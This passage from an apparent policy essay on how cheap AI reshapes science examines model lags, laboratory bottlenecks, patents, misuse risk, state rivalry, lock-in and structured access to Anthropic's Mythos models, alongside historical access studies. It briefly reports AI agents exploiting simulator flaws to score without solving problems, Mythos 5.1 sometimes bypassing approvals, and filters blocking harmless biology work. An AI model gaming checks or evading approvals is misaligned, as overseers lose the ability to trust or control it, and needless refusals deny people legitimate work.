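| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Two recent open-weight models | 93 and 177 days |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | A general index of ability, average since January | 4 months |
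| Barry, 2026 | Ability in cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) estimated the lag for two models, at 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 for Amazon Ergo. Epoch AI found that the average gap on its index was about the same as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and that it had widened slightly since October 2025. Barry found a longer lag in cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The difference between public and private test results in *How far behind are open models* suggests that some developers tune their models to tests they can see. Research problems are more like private tests, since nobody has the answers beforehand, so the longer estimates may be the better guide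 for science.

A short lag still matters a great deal when the first discoverer takes the reward. Suppose a leading company spends $100,000 on a famous problem and solves it. A university that repeats the run a year later for $7,700 can check the result, teach from it and build on it, but the company already has the credit and any patent. But a lag matters less for problems the leader passed over. If a treatment for a rare disease would earn only $20,000, a company won't spend $100,000 to look for it. A year later the search costs less than the treatment would earn, and a charity or small laboratory could afford it even if the treatment earned nothing. Falling prices therefore help most with neglected questions and follow-on research, and least with problems that everyone wants to solve first.

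Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, adds that the leading companies' models are also getting cheaper to run at any given level of capability. Open-weight models therefore threaten those companies less than their low price suggests.

The supply of open-weight models also depends on their developers' interests. Meta gave away its Llama models while its income came from advertising, so it lost few sales by doing so. Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, calls such releases "strategic market openness" and expects competition for technological leadership to sustain them. A company that took the lead might see less reason to keep releasing its models. Even if many groups have capable models, they do not necessarily share what they find. Cheap models make it affordable for groups to build a commons or for rival blocs to work separately.

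### The validation bottleneck

Cheaper thinking speeds up only part of a research project. The effect on the whole follows a formula that computer engineers know as Amdahl's law:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Here *s* is the share of the original time that AI accelerates, and *k* is how many times faster that share becomes. A 100-week project might have 60 weeks of reading, planning and analysis and 40 weeks of laboratory work. If AI makes the first part 100 times faster, that part takes 0.6 weeks and the whole project takes 40.6 weeks. The project is then about 2.5 times faster, and laboratory work takes up more than 98% of the time.

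At that point, making the AI another ten times faster would save about four days, while doubling the speed of the laboratory would save 20 weeks. Anyone who wanted results sooner would pay far more for laboratory time than for a better model, so bargaining power may pass to the owners of laboratories, instruments and trial capacity. In mathematics, computers can also do the checking, so *s* can be close to 1. If AI makes 99% of the work 100 times faster, the whole project becomes about 50 times faster, and power stays with those who own the models and the compute.

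Laboratory owners gain control only if others cannot easily build or rent the same capacity. Twenty competing contract laboratories would have to charge close to their costs. By contrast, a particle collider has few substitutes, and so does a hospital network with thousands of patients willing to join trials. Tomašev and colleagues expect patients to become scarcer as AI designs treatments for narrower groups, because each trial will have fewer suitable volunteers. Long before AI scientists arrived, the inflation-adjusted cost of developing an approved drug was doubling about every nine years, a trend called Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backwards, after Moore's law about the progress of computer chips). But the cost of reading a human genome has fallen by several orders of magnitude, so physical work does not always stay expensive.

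AI could also reduce the amount of testing. The formula treats the laboratory work as fixed, but an AI that doubles the success rate of its designs halves the number of tests needed for each success. In the example, that would cut the project to 20.6 weeks. Simulations can weed out weak ideas before laboratory testing, though Tomašev and colleagues warn that AI agents are good at finding flaws in a simulator that let them score well without solving the real problem. Epoch AI's 2025 forecast, *AI in 2030*, predicted that physical research would advance proportionally less than digital research by the end of the decade. It also predicted strong incentives to break through the bottlenecks, which would mean heavy investment in automated laboratories. If a few AI companies made that investment, they would control the laboratories as well as the AI.

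### Growth models of automated research

Economists have built the same bottleneck into models of long-run growth. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones did so in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). Their model treats research as a large set of tasks, some done by people and some by machines. In simplified form, research output is

R = (s·X₁^ρ + (1 − s)·X₂^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where *X₁* is the amount of each automated task that gets done, *X₂* is the amount of each remaining task, and *ρ* describes how well plenty of one makes up for a shortage of the other. With *ρ* = −1, this is exactly the speed-up formula. The choice of *ρ* matters enormously, as the next table shows for the same improvement, in which 60% of tasks become 100 times faster.

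| How well tasks can replace one another | ρ | Speed-up of the whole |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | −∞ | None |
| Poorly | −1 | 2.5 times |
| Moderately | 0 (as a limit) | 16 times |
| Perfectly | 1 | 60 times |

Aghion, Jones and Jones mainly consider values of *ρ* below zero, where a shortage of any essential task holds back the rest. This seems right for most laboratory science, since reading cannot replace a clinical trial. In a competitive market, the scarce tasks would also earn most of the income. With *ρ* = −1, the slow 40% of tasks would earn more than 98% of research income. This is the economic case for expecting laboratory owners to gain power.

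People can also move between tasks. If everyone whose work AI took over could do laboratory work instead, the remaining tasks would get 2.5 times as many workers, and the speed-up would rise from 2.5 to about 6. This assumes that a mathematician can retrain as a technician and that extra staff make the work go faster. The second assumption does not always hold, since more nurses can enrol patients sooner but cannot shorten a five-year follow-up.

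The growth model then adds an assumption about whether each discovery makes the next one easier or harder. If machines did every research task, society kept investing part of its output in more machines, and past discoveries made later ones easier, growth would accelerate without limit. If discoveries get harder to make, even full automation may not have this effect. Leaving some essential tasks to people can also prevent it. The model covers a whole economy and does not separate a leading company from its followers, so it cannot show who would end up in control. It does identify two things to watch: which research tasks are still hard to automate, and who owns the means of doing them.

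### Patents on AI-made discoveries

A discoverer who cannot get a patent can publish the result or keep it secret. US patent law requires a human inventor. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler filed applications naming his AI system, DABUS, as the sole inventor. The US appeals court for patent cases ruled against him in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), as did the UK Supreme Court in 2023, and the European Patent Office refused his applications. South Africa granted him a patent in 2021, but its patent office does not examine the substance of applications.

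Under these rulings, people can still patent what they invent with AI. In November 2025 the US Patent and Trademark Office told its examiners to treat AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment. A person counts as the inventor if they formed a definite idea of the complete, working invention. A scientist who guided an AI through many designs may well meet that test, but someone who only told a team of agents to find a better catalyst may not. Examiners seldom investigate who had an idea, so a company could probably get the patent anyway. But a rival accused of copying could later ask a court to cancel the patent because no human conceived the invention.

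Some discoveries, such as theorems, cannot be patented even with a human inventor. The US patents on purified natural substances that Nelson described have also become harder to get since 2013, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Myriad Genetics* that isolating a natural stretch of DNA does not make it patentable.

Whether weak patents lead to openness or secrecy depends partly on what rivals can learn from the product. A chemist can analyse a pill, so a drug company gains little by hiding the molecule. A manufacturing process is much easier to hide, because customers never see it. Even without a patent, US law protects a new drug from copies that rely on the original company's trials, whether a person or an AI invented it. This protection lasts five years from approval for conventional drugs and 12 years for biological ones. Sales during that time may be enough to pay for some trials, though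 patents usually last longer.

Cheap AI makes some trade secrets less valuable, because the law does not protect them against a rival who finds the same thing independently. If an AI found a process by reasoning from public information for $100,000, a rival might find it a year later for $7,700. Secrets that rest on years of private experiments would last much longer, so firms with large private datasets have the most to gain from secrecy, and their secrecy favours fragmentation. Publication counters this, because once someone publishes a usable description of an invention, others generally cannot patent it. A public body could therefore run AI scientists to put results in the public domain before anyone claims them.

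### Disagreement about which forces will dominate

Forecasts differ on whether the AI market will become concentrated. *AI and the Economy* (2026) argues that industries that rely heavily on AI tend towards concentration, because average costs keep falling as output grows. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) expects a market more like electricity supply, with many providers, prices close to cost and most of the value going to users. Goldstein and Salib describe a possible 2045 in which four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year and keep only 1% as profit. They think governments should leave the market alone for now, partly because temporary profits reward innovation. Korinek and Vipra worry more about a dominant firm. They compare AI with the early internet platforms, which competed fiercely for years until only a few survived.

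Past forecasts have proved unreliable. In a first draft from September 2023, Korinek and Vipra described a market with one clear leader, GPT-4. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had produced models that surpassed the original GPT-4. This is a reason not to be sure that an early lead will last. It is weaker evidence that competition will continue, since platform markets also had many entrants early on.

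Part of the disagreement disappears if we separate what AI services cost from who makes discoveries first. Goldstein and Salib make a good case that competition will keep ordinary AI services cheap. Even so, one or two companies could always be a few months ahead and make most of the discoveries that reward whoever gets there first. For science, how far ahead those companies are and how willing they are to release their best models matter more than the price of last year's model.

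The comparison with electricity also suggests a mixed outcome. In many countries power stations compete, but a single regulated company owns the wires in each area. AI-assisted science could similarly have many suppliers of models but only a few owners of advanced chips, large instruments or trial networks. Korinek and Vipra suggest applying a rule from utility law that similar customers get the same service at the same price. They proposed it for AI models, but if testing becomes the scarce input, the rule may be needed more for laboratories.

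## Strategic arguments about misuse, rivalry and lasting control

A rule requiring equal service for similar customers assumes that none of them is dangerous. Philosophers and political theorists have made three arguments from more pessimistic assumptions: some people would use a discovery to kill, states treat science as a source of power, and whoever gains control may keep it.

### Discoveries that let a few people do great harm

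The argument from misuse has four premises and a conclusion:

1. If research continues, it will eventually find a way for a small group to cause mass destruction with easily available means.
2. Among all the people able to use it, a few would want to.
3. No authority can reliably stop every one of them.
4. Open publication and open-weight AI scientists put such methods within more people's reach.
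5. Therefore open science is dangerous for discoveries of this kind, and somebody should control access to them.

The first three premises come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot watch and intercept everyone, there is no reliable way to solve global problems when national security is at stake, and some people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves. Devastation here means the death of at least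 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Bostrom's main example concerns the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Bostrom imagines that Szilard had found that a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass were enough to make a bomb. Szilard could not have persuaded colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, which would have spread the secret. If the government had banned nuclear physics, the expelled students would have tried to guess the reason. Scientists abroad would have found the method independently. Because secrecy eventually fails in this story, the example supports the premises better than the conclusion. Closing science gains time, but Bostrom's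 general remedy is much stronger policing and global governance. He also suggests narrower measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine.

The risk that someone will use a destructive method grows with the number of people who can. Suppose each of them has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in any year. With 1,000 such people, the yearly risk is 0.1%. With a million, it is 63%. Restricting access to 1,000 people would still leave a risk of about 5% over 50 years.

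Experiments can partly show how far AI has brought dangerous methods within reach. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of laboratory skills that resemble those needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked without human guidance. All of them could use the internet, and 77 also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. The main measure was whether they completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. There was no significant difference between the groups, with four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completing all three.

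The AI group did better on some parts of the work, such as growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the other group. That difference was just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, which suggests that many participants needed to see the manual techniques demonstrated.

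The trial does not rule out a real effect, even from 2025 models. So few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial is even weaker evidence about later models. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that nearly half of the proteins designed by its Mythos 5.1 model bound to their targets in laboratory tests, so the design errors that held back novices in 2025 may be a poor guide to current systems. The trial also did not include trained biologists, who can spot a model's mistakes, or robots that could do the physical work. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. But the trial was easier than reality in some ways, because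 participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials.

### Whether access helps attackers or defenders

Opponents of restriction reply that access also speeds up defences. Cybersecurity is the best place to test this, because finding a flaw in a program can give an attacker a way in or show the owner what to repair. From April 2026 about 50 organisations searched their own software with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had withheld from the public. By June they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The slow part was now checking, reporting and repairing them.

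That delay favours attackers, who need only one unrepaired flaw. In a joint report cited by the news site CyberScoop, three security organisations expected attackers with AI to overwhelm many defenders in the near term. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quoted a leaked Anthropic draft, which predicted that coming models would find ways to attack much faster than defenders could respond. Wide access therefore helps defenders most if they get it first and can repair flaws quickly.

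Biology is less favourable to defenders than software is. A software company can send a fix to millions of machines in a day, but a vaccine needs trials, factories and people willing to take it. The slow physical testing that Tomašev and colleagues describe also burdens defenders more than attackers, who do not need to prove that anything is safe. The case for open access is therefore stronger for software flaws than for pathogens.

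Another reply is that restriction concentrates power, because whoever guards dangerous knowledge can also misuse it or keep out competitors. The Centre for Future Generations accepts both concerns in *The future of AI*, arguing that open-weight models help to prevent concentration of power but require strong defences against misuse. Most research is far from producing a catastrophic technology, so the misuse argument supports controls on a few subjects, such as how to make a pathogen spread more easily, and gives no reason to close astronomy or most of mathematics. But a guardian with authority over a few subjects may find reasons to add more.

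### Why rival states stop sharing

Even if no discovery were dangerous in private hands, governments might still close their borders to research. The reasoning is:

1. States value a discovery partly for the lead it gives them over rivals.
2. Each state gains from using others' discoveries but loses some of its lead by sharing its own.
3. Nobody can force a state to share.
4. Therefore each state keeps its discoveries to itself, even when all would gain from exchange.

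Suppose access to the other's discoveries is worth 3 to each of two states, and sharing its own costs each of them 2.

| | B shares | B closes |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | A gets 1, B gets 1 | A gets −2, B gets 3 |
| **A closes** | A gets 3, B gets −2 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

Whatever B does, A gets 2 more by closing than by sharing, and the same is true of B. Both therefore close and get 0 each, although each would have got 1 if both had shared. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

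The dilemma arises only if the loss from sharing is greater than 0 and less than 3. A state that loses nothing by publishing work on a childhood disease has no reason to hide it. If the loss is greater than 3, both states are better off when neither shares. How large the loss seems depends largely on how a government sees the field. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) argues that AI's new hacking abilities are another reason for the United States and its allies to keep a "decisive lead" in AI. A government that thinks this way will expect to lose a lot by sharing AI research in general, including work with no military use.

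Repetition can make sharing worthwhile. Suppose each state shares until the other closes, and then closes for good. A state that keeps sharing gets 1 every year, while one that closes gets 3 once and nothing afterwards. If a state values next year's payoff at a fraction *d* of this year's, sharing is at least as good when

1 / (1 − d) ≥ 3, which means d ≥ 2/3.

Governments that expect to deal with each other for decades may easily meet this condition, but it is harder to meet if they think AI might soon give one side a permanent victory. If closing for one year were worth 10 instead of 3, *d* would have to be at least 0.9.

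Verification matters because a state may be able to cheat unnoticed. If it can hide its closure for a year, it collects 3 twice, and the required *d* rises from 0.67 to 0.82. AI-assisted science is difficult to monitor because foreign observers can count the papers and datasets a country releases but not the results it keeps on its own servers. One false accusation could also end the exchange for good. A rule of closing for a year and then trying again would be more forgiving but would deter cheating less.

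A treaty can change the payoffs directly. If closing brought a penalty of more than 2, sharing would be the better choice every year, whatever the other state did. No court can collect a fine from an unwilling great power, so the penalty has to be one that the other members are happy to impose. Exclusion from a jointly owned instrument is such a penalty, because the remaining members get more time on it. States can also limit a treaty to subjects where they lose little by sharing, such as tracking diseases.

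The table treats each state as a single decision-maker. But when governments cut ties, as they did during both world wars, scientists and companies lose colleagues, data and customers, and may press governments to restore them.

### How control could outlast the people who set it up

An arrangement can become hard to leave without anyone planning it. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), by the economist W. Brian Arthur, explains how this happens when a technology has *increasing returns*, meaning that it becomes more attractive as more people use it. Suppose laboratories choose one at a time, in random order, between two systems for running experiments. Half prefer system A by 4 points and half prefer B by 4, but each also gains 1 point for every laboratory already using the system it chooses. Once A is five laboratories ahead, every later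 laboratory chooses A, even those that like B better. If the laboratories had chosen in a different order, B could have won. When small early events decide the later outcome in this way, the process is called *path dependence*.

Leaving is then a coordination problem. If 100 laboratories use A and a new system is 20 points better for everybody, a laboratory that switches alone will still be about 80 points worse off. AI may weaken this lock-in, since agents that can translate data and rewrite software make switching easier.

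The argument for much longer persistence concerns political control:

1. Past regimes ended because leaders died, successors wanted something else, officials defected or rivals defeated them.
2. Advanced AI could let a regime preserve its aims exactly and replace its officials with loyal machines.
3. A regime that controlled most of the world's power would have no rival able to defeat it.
4. Therefore such a regime could last for a very long time.

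The blog Cold Takes argues that much changes whenever powerful people die, even if they have tried to pass power to children or allies. Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* describes the kind of world that would satisfy the third premise. A *singleton* is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, such as a world government or a dominant AI. It would solve the problem of misuse because it could police dangerous research everywhere, and the problem of rivalry because it would have no rivals to race against. However, nobody outside it could correct its mistakes.

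Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman gave the most detailed version of the argument in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly all the mental work people do. They observed that computers can store a detailed statement of an institution's goals, keep many copies and correct any errors. AI systems that shared those goals could then interpret and enforce them. They argued that such an institution could last for millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and let it defend itself. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* lists AI-enforced institutions and a global concentration of power among several developments that could have extremely long-lasting effects, though its author is not very confident that they will happen.

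The historical turnover of institutions is a reason to doubt that lock-in could last millions of years. An institution with a 1% chance of ending each year has only a 37% chance of surviving a century. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it would need a yearly risk below about seven in ten million, and no historical record could establish a rate that low. The claim therefore depends on the argument that AI would remove the old causes of collapse. Lock-in for 50 years requires much less stability. A yearly risk of 1.4% gives an even chance, and many universities and governments have lasted longer than that without AI.

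Unexpected technical advances have also ended many leads. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to match Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. But a regime that controlled research worldwide could avoid some surprises by forbidding work that might weaken it, though only if no independent bloc remained to carry on that work.

Defection is the hardest cause of collapse to judge. Human staff leave, leak and make mistakes. For example, the Anthropic draft about Mythos became public through a badly configured website. AI systems might leak less, but nobody can yet guarantee their loyalty, and Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 could still sometimes bypass approvals. The second premise requires AI systems that stay loyal for generations, even in situations their makers did not foresee, and present methods are far from achieving this.

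### The arrangement that is hardest to leave

Worldwide concentration of control looks hardest to reverse if the controller also commands the police and the military. Everyone else would lack the models and laboratories to build an alternative, and the controller would have a motive and the means to stop them. A single company's lead is much less secure because competitors can catch up, staff can leave, and a government can overrule it.

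Fragmentation also persists because a state that opens up alone gets the worst payoff in the table. Governments may therefore keep their science separate for decades, even while wishing everyone would share. But two blocs can start with one small exchange and expand it if both keep their word. They also remain independent enough to learn from each other's failures. The larger long-term danger is that one bloc wins the race and fragmentation gives way to worldwide concentration.

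A commons is the easiest arrangement to leave, since members can stop contributing and keep copies of everything, but they cannot undo earlier releases. This favours open sharing by default, with a way to delay or restrict the few releases that could do irreversible harm.

### Structured access and Claude Mythos Preview

Structured access, in which approved people use a model on its owner's servers, is a middle course. Anthropic chose this for Mythos Preview in April 2026 after finding that the model could surpass all but the most skilled people at discovering and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic, the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

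Anthropic gave access for defensive use to 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It offered up to $100 million in usage credits. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. The Financial Times reported that these included NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

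The same method now governs some scientific work. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are one model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while vetted cybersecurity and life-science professionals can apply for Mythos. Anthropic has since worked with the US government to open the access programme it was preparing in August. By the time Anthropic published *Claude Mythos 5.2*, life scientists could apply through the programme for the company's strongest model. The public version's filters can also block harmless work, though Anthropic later cut their interruptions of ordinary biology and medical questions by 85%.

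Structured access reduces the number of possible attackers while still letting some defenders use the model. The owner can also withdraw permission later. The protection lasts only until somebody releases a comparable model without controls, which Anthropic expected could happen within a year. That is enough time to repair a great deal of software but a short time for developing a vaccine.

### Who approves the users

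The company that owns the model gains this power first. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. Approved security firms can build products that rivals without access may be unable to match. In science, approval could similarly determine which laboratory gets a result first.

The criteria favour established institutions. OpenAI asks applicants to its biology programme for proof of identity, an institutional affiliation and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. Its earlier *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions that have service agreements with the company. These conditions help screen out impostors, though an approved insider could still misuse the model. They also disadvantage independent researchers and people whose ideas fall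 outside their employer's usual work.

Governments can override a company's decisions about who may use its models. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to deny Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent and fair process set out in law, and that this order did not meet that standard.

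Two weeks later the Commerce Department let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). OpenAI also limited an early release of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. Bove (2026) reported that Anthropic had restored worldwide access to Fable 5 by 1 July. The episode shows how quickly an owner can withdraw a dangerous model and how quickly scientists who depend on it can lose access. Researchers outside the United States had no vote in the company's or the government's decision.

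In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body bringing together public and private organisations might eventually take over its large cybersecurity projects. A similar body for science could publish its criteria, explain its refusals and hear appeals from researchers in any country. It would control access only if the law required both the model's owner and the government to follow its decisions.

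## Historical evidence from opening and closing research inputs

Fable 5 was available again within three weeks of the June 2026 order, too soon for anyone to measure how much the interruption harmed science. Older disputes over access to gene sequences, laboratory mice and satellite images have longer records. Companies and governments restricted these inputs and then reopened them, and economists have measured what scientists did with them under each set of terms.

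### How to isolate the effect of access

Comparing open materials with closed ones is not enough to show the effect of openness, because the two usually differ in other ways. A company may restrict access to the genes that look most profitable, and scientists may deposit the cell cultures that colleagues often request. Economists call this *selection*, and it can make openness look better or worse than it is.

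The usual remedy is *difference-in-differences*. Economists look for a natural experiment that changed access to some materials, then compare those materials with similar ones whose terms stayed the same. Suppose papers about two kinds of mouse each attract 20 citations a year. One kind becomes easier to obtain, and its papers then get 21 citations a year, while papers about the other kind drop to 15 because interest in old work fades. A before-and-after comparison of the first kind shows a gain of 5%. But without the change, its papers would presumably have dropped to 15 too, so easier access raised their citations by 40%. The method assumes that both kinds would have followed the same path without the change, but economists can check whether their paths matched only in the years before it.

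Citations are the most common measure of follow-on research in these studies. Scientists who use a particular mouse normally cite the paper that introduced it, so citation counts track use fairly well. But they are a poor guide to whether the later results were true or important.

### Celera's two years of control over genes

In 1998 a new company, Celera, set out to sequence the human genome in competition with the publicly funded Human Genome Project. The public laboratories posted each sequence online within 24 hours. Celera published a draft genome in February 2001 and then stopped sequencing it. The public project continued and by 2003 had sequenced every gene in Celera's draft. Between those dates, scientists could get the sequences of 1,682 genes, about 6% of the total, only on Celera's terms.

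Those terms were not especially harsh for academics. According to Williams (2012) in *Intellectual property rights and innovation*, anyone could view the data free of charge after agreeing not to redistribute or commercialise them, and academics could use them in non-commercial research and publish the results. Anyone who wanted to use the data commercially had to negotiate a licence, and drug companies paid $5 million to $15 million a year for the database. Companies signed up even though they knew the data would be free by 2003.

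Williams compared Celera's genes with 2,851 others that became public in 2001.

| Outcome by 2009 | Celera genes | Other genes |
|---|---|---|
| Publications per gene since 2001 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| At least tentative link to a disease or trait | 40% | 56% |
| Well-established link | 4.6% | 7.3% |
| Used in a diagnostic test | 3.0% | 5.4% |

Selection explains part of the gap. The public project had targeted genes that scientists already suspected of causing disease, which left Celera with less promising ones on average. When Williams adjusted for earlier publications on each gene and for its position in the genome, the gap in publications shrank from 0.88 to 0.26. The adjusted shortfalls range from about 12% of the average for publications to 28% for tentative links, and Williams puts the overall effect at 20% to 30%.

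Williams also followed the same genes over time. Once a gene entered the public domain, scientists published about 0.11 more papers on it each year, a large increase given that the average gene had only 0.24. The increase was immediate and lasting, so scientists were not just holding back papers until the restrictions ended.

A further test used Celera's genes alone. The public project sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and 635 in 2003, and earlier publications about a gene did not predict the year it was sequenced. The two groups soon had similar numbers of new papers each year, but the genes sequenced in 2003 still had fewer known links to traits several years later. The data are consistent with knowledge of a gene falling a year behind for each extra year under Celera's terms, and not catching up.

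Research suffered even though academics had free access to the data. One scientist told Williams she was unsure whether the terms let her share it with her own graduate students. Many academics also hoped to commercialise their work. A company with an idea for a diagnostic test had to reveal it to Celera, which was developing its own tests and could copy it. Celera also seems to have negotiated most licences after the other company had paid for its research and had little bargaining power left.

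None of this shows that society would have been better off without Celera. After Celera appeared, the public project moved its target for finishing from 2005 to 2003. If a gene lost a year of research for each year it was restricted, the average loss across all 27,882 genes was about 30 days. Assuming that all genes mattered equally, Celera's entry would have made up for that loss if it led to the average gene being sequenced just over a month sooner. Some of the missing research may also have moved to other genes. Williams concludes more narrowly that, once Celera had the data, a different way of paying the company might have been better, such as a government buying the rights and releasing everything immediately.

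### Engineered mice after DuPont eased its terms

The chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two methods of engineering laboratory mice. One produced Cre-lox mice, which let researchers switch genes on in chosen types of cell, and the other produced Onco mice, which are prone to cancer. DuPont required costly licences and annual progress reports, according to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016). The company also claimed rights over whatever later came out of the research. In agreements with the US National Institutes of Health in 1998 and 1999, it dropped these demands for academic researchers, who then had only to fill in a one-page form and pay a small fee.

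*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) tracked citations to 130 papers that had introduced Cre-lox or Onco mice and compared them with citations to 2,041 papers about mice that the agreements did not cover. Most of the comparison papers were about "knock-out" mice. The University of Utah owned a patent on these mice but did not enforce it.

Murray and colleagues allowed two years for publishing delays and found that citations to the newly accessible mice were about 30% higher than expected from the comparison group. The increase was 22% in the first three years and 43% after that. They then sorted the citations by whether they were new in some respect for a given mouse.

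| Feature of the citing paper | New for that mouse | Seen before for that mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Senior author | +38% | +13% |
| Institution | +27% | +13% |
| Journal | +38% | +20% |
| Keywords | +26% | Slight fall |

The small changes for existing authors and existing keywords could be due to chance. If the extra papers had only repeated earlier work, existing keywords would have risen along with new ones. The pattern fits Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein's model, which predicts that academic freedom leads to more varied research, provided researchers can get what they need.

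The two agreements had different effects. Cre-lox mice had been hard to obtain before their agreement, and citations to them in basic-research journals more than doubled afterward. Onco mice had already been available from a nonprofit laboratory, but DuPont had claims on later products. Citations to them rose by 57% in applied journals and did not change significantly in basic ones. Supplying the mice therefore seems to have encouraged exploration, and removing claims on later income seems to have encouraged development. The sample included only 28 Cre-lox papers, so the size of the Cre-lox increase is uncertain.

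Some of the growth may have come from researchers who switched from other mice. The extra citations amount to only about 1% of all citations to the comparison papers, so switching could hardly have distorted the 30% estimate. But if researchers did switch, mouse research as a whole may have grown much less than 30%.

In the final version of the study, Murray and colleagues also found that the agreements did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice. This is rare evidence on whether openness discourages people from making research inputs, but discouragement was less likely in this case because academics had their own reasons to make new mice and DuPont's methods already existed.

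### Cell cultures that somebody has checked

Access helps less when scientists cannot trust what they receive. From the 1960s to the 1990s, cells from one patient, Henrietta Lacks, contaminated dozens of supposedly different cell cultures and misled cancer researchers about what they were studying. Biological resource centres try to prevent such mistakes by authenticating living materials, storing them and supplying them to laboratories.

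In *Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants*, Furman and Stern (2011) measured how much the largest of these centres, the American Type Culture Collection, helped. They matched 108 papers whose materials had moved there from less accessible collections with 108 similar papers whose materials had not moved. The moves often happened for reasons unrelated to the materials (Furman and Stern, 2006 draft), so the centre was not just picking the most popular items.

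*How research goes viral* (Dizikes, 2012) reports that citations rose by 57% to 135% after the moves. The gain was 70% for papers in leading biology journals and 116% for papers in lesser-known ones. The centre's checks may have given scientists a reason to trust work that lacked a famous journal's endorsement, or its catalogue may have made obscure materials easier to find. The comparison cannot separate these explanations because the centre both checks and distributes materials. It is therefore unclear whether an archive of AI-generated results would get most of the gain from hosting files alone or would also have to test them.

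Furman and Stern roughly estimated that resource centres cut the cost of each additional citation by a factor of ten. If that is even approximately right, funders may get more research from maintaining shared collections than from paying for a few more projects.

### Cheaper satellite images

Satellite images are more like AI models than mice are, because they cost almost nothing to copy. The US Landsat satellites have photographed the Earth's surface since 1972. In the 1980s the government handed sales to a private company, which charged up to several thousand dollars an image and restricted sharing. The government later cut the price and lifted the restrictions.

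In *Improving Data Access Democratizes and Diversifies Science* (2020), Abhishek Nagaraj, Esther Shears and Mathijs de Vaan matched about 24,000 publications that used Landsat images with the almost 3,000 places that scientists had studied. Better access raised the amount and quality of this research. Scientists in developing countries and at lower-ranked universities gained most. Newcomers tended to study neglected regions near their homes and to introduce new topics.

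The effect of a price cut that applies to every scientist is harder to evaluate than that of an agreement covering two kinds of mouse, since computers were also getting cheaper over the same period. Still, the shift towards neglected regions close to home is what one would expect if price had been keeping local researchers out. This may be the most important result of the group for the choice of research questions, because wealthy laboratories could always have bought images of those regions, but few had.

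### Gene patents that made little difference

Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, reached a very different result for patents on human genes. They linked the gene sequences in successful and unsuccessful US patent applications to later research and commercial investment. Patented genes had looked more valuable even before they were patented, so simply comparing them with unpatented genes could have hidden harm from the patents. For Celera's genes, the bias instead exaggerated the harm.

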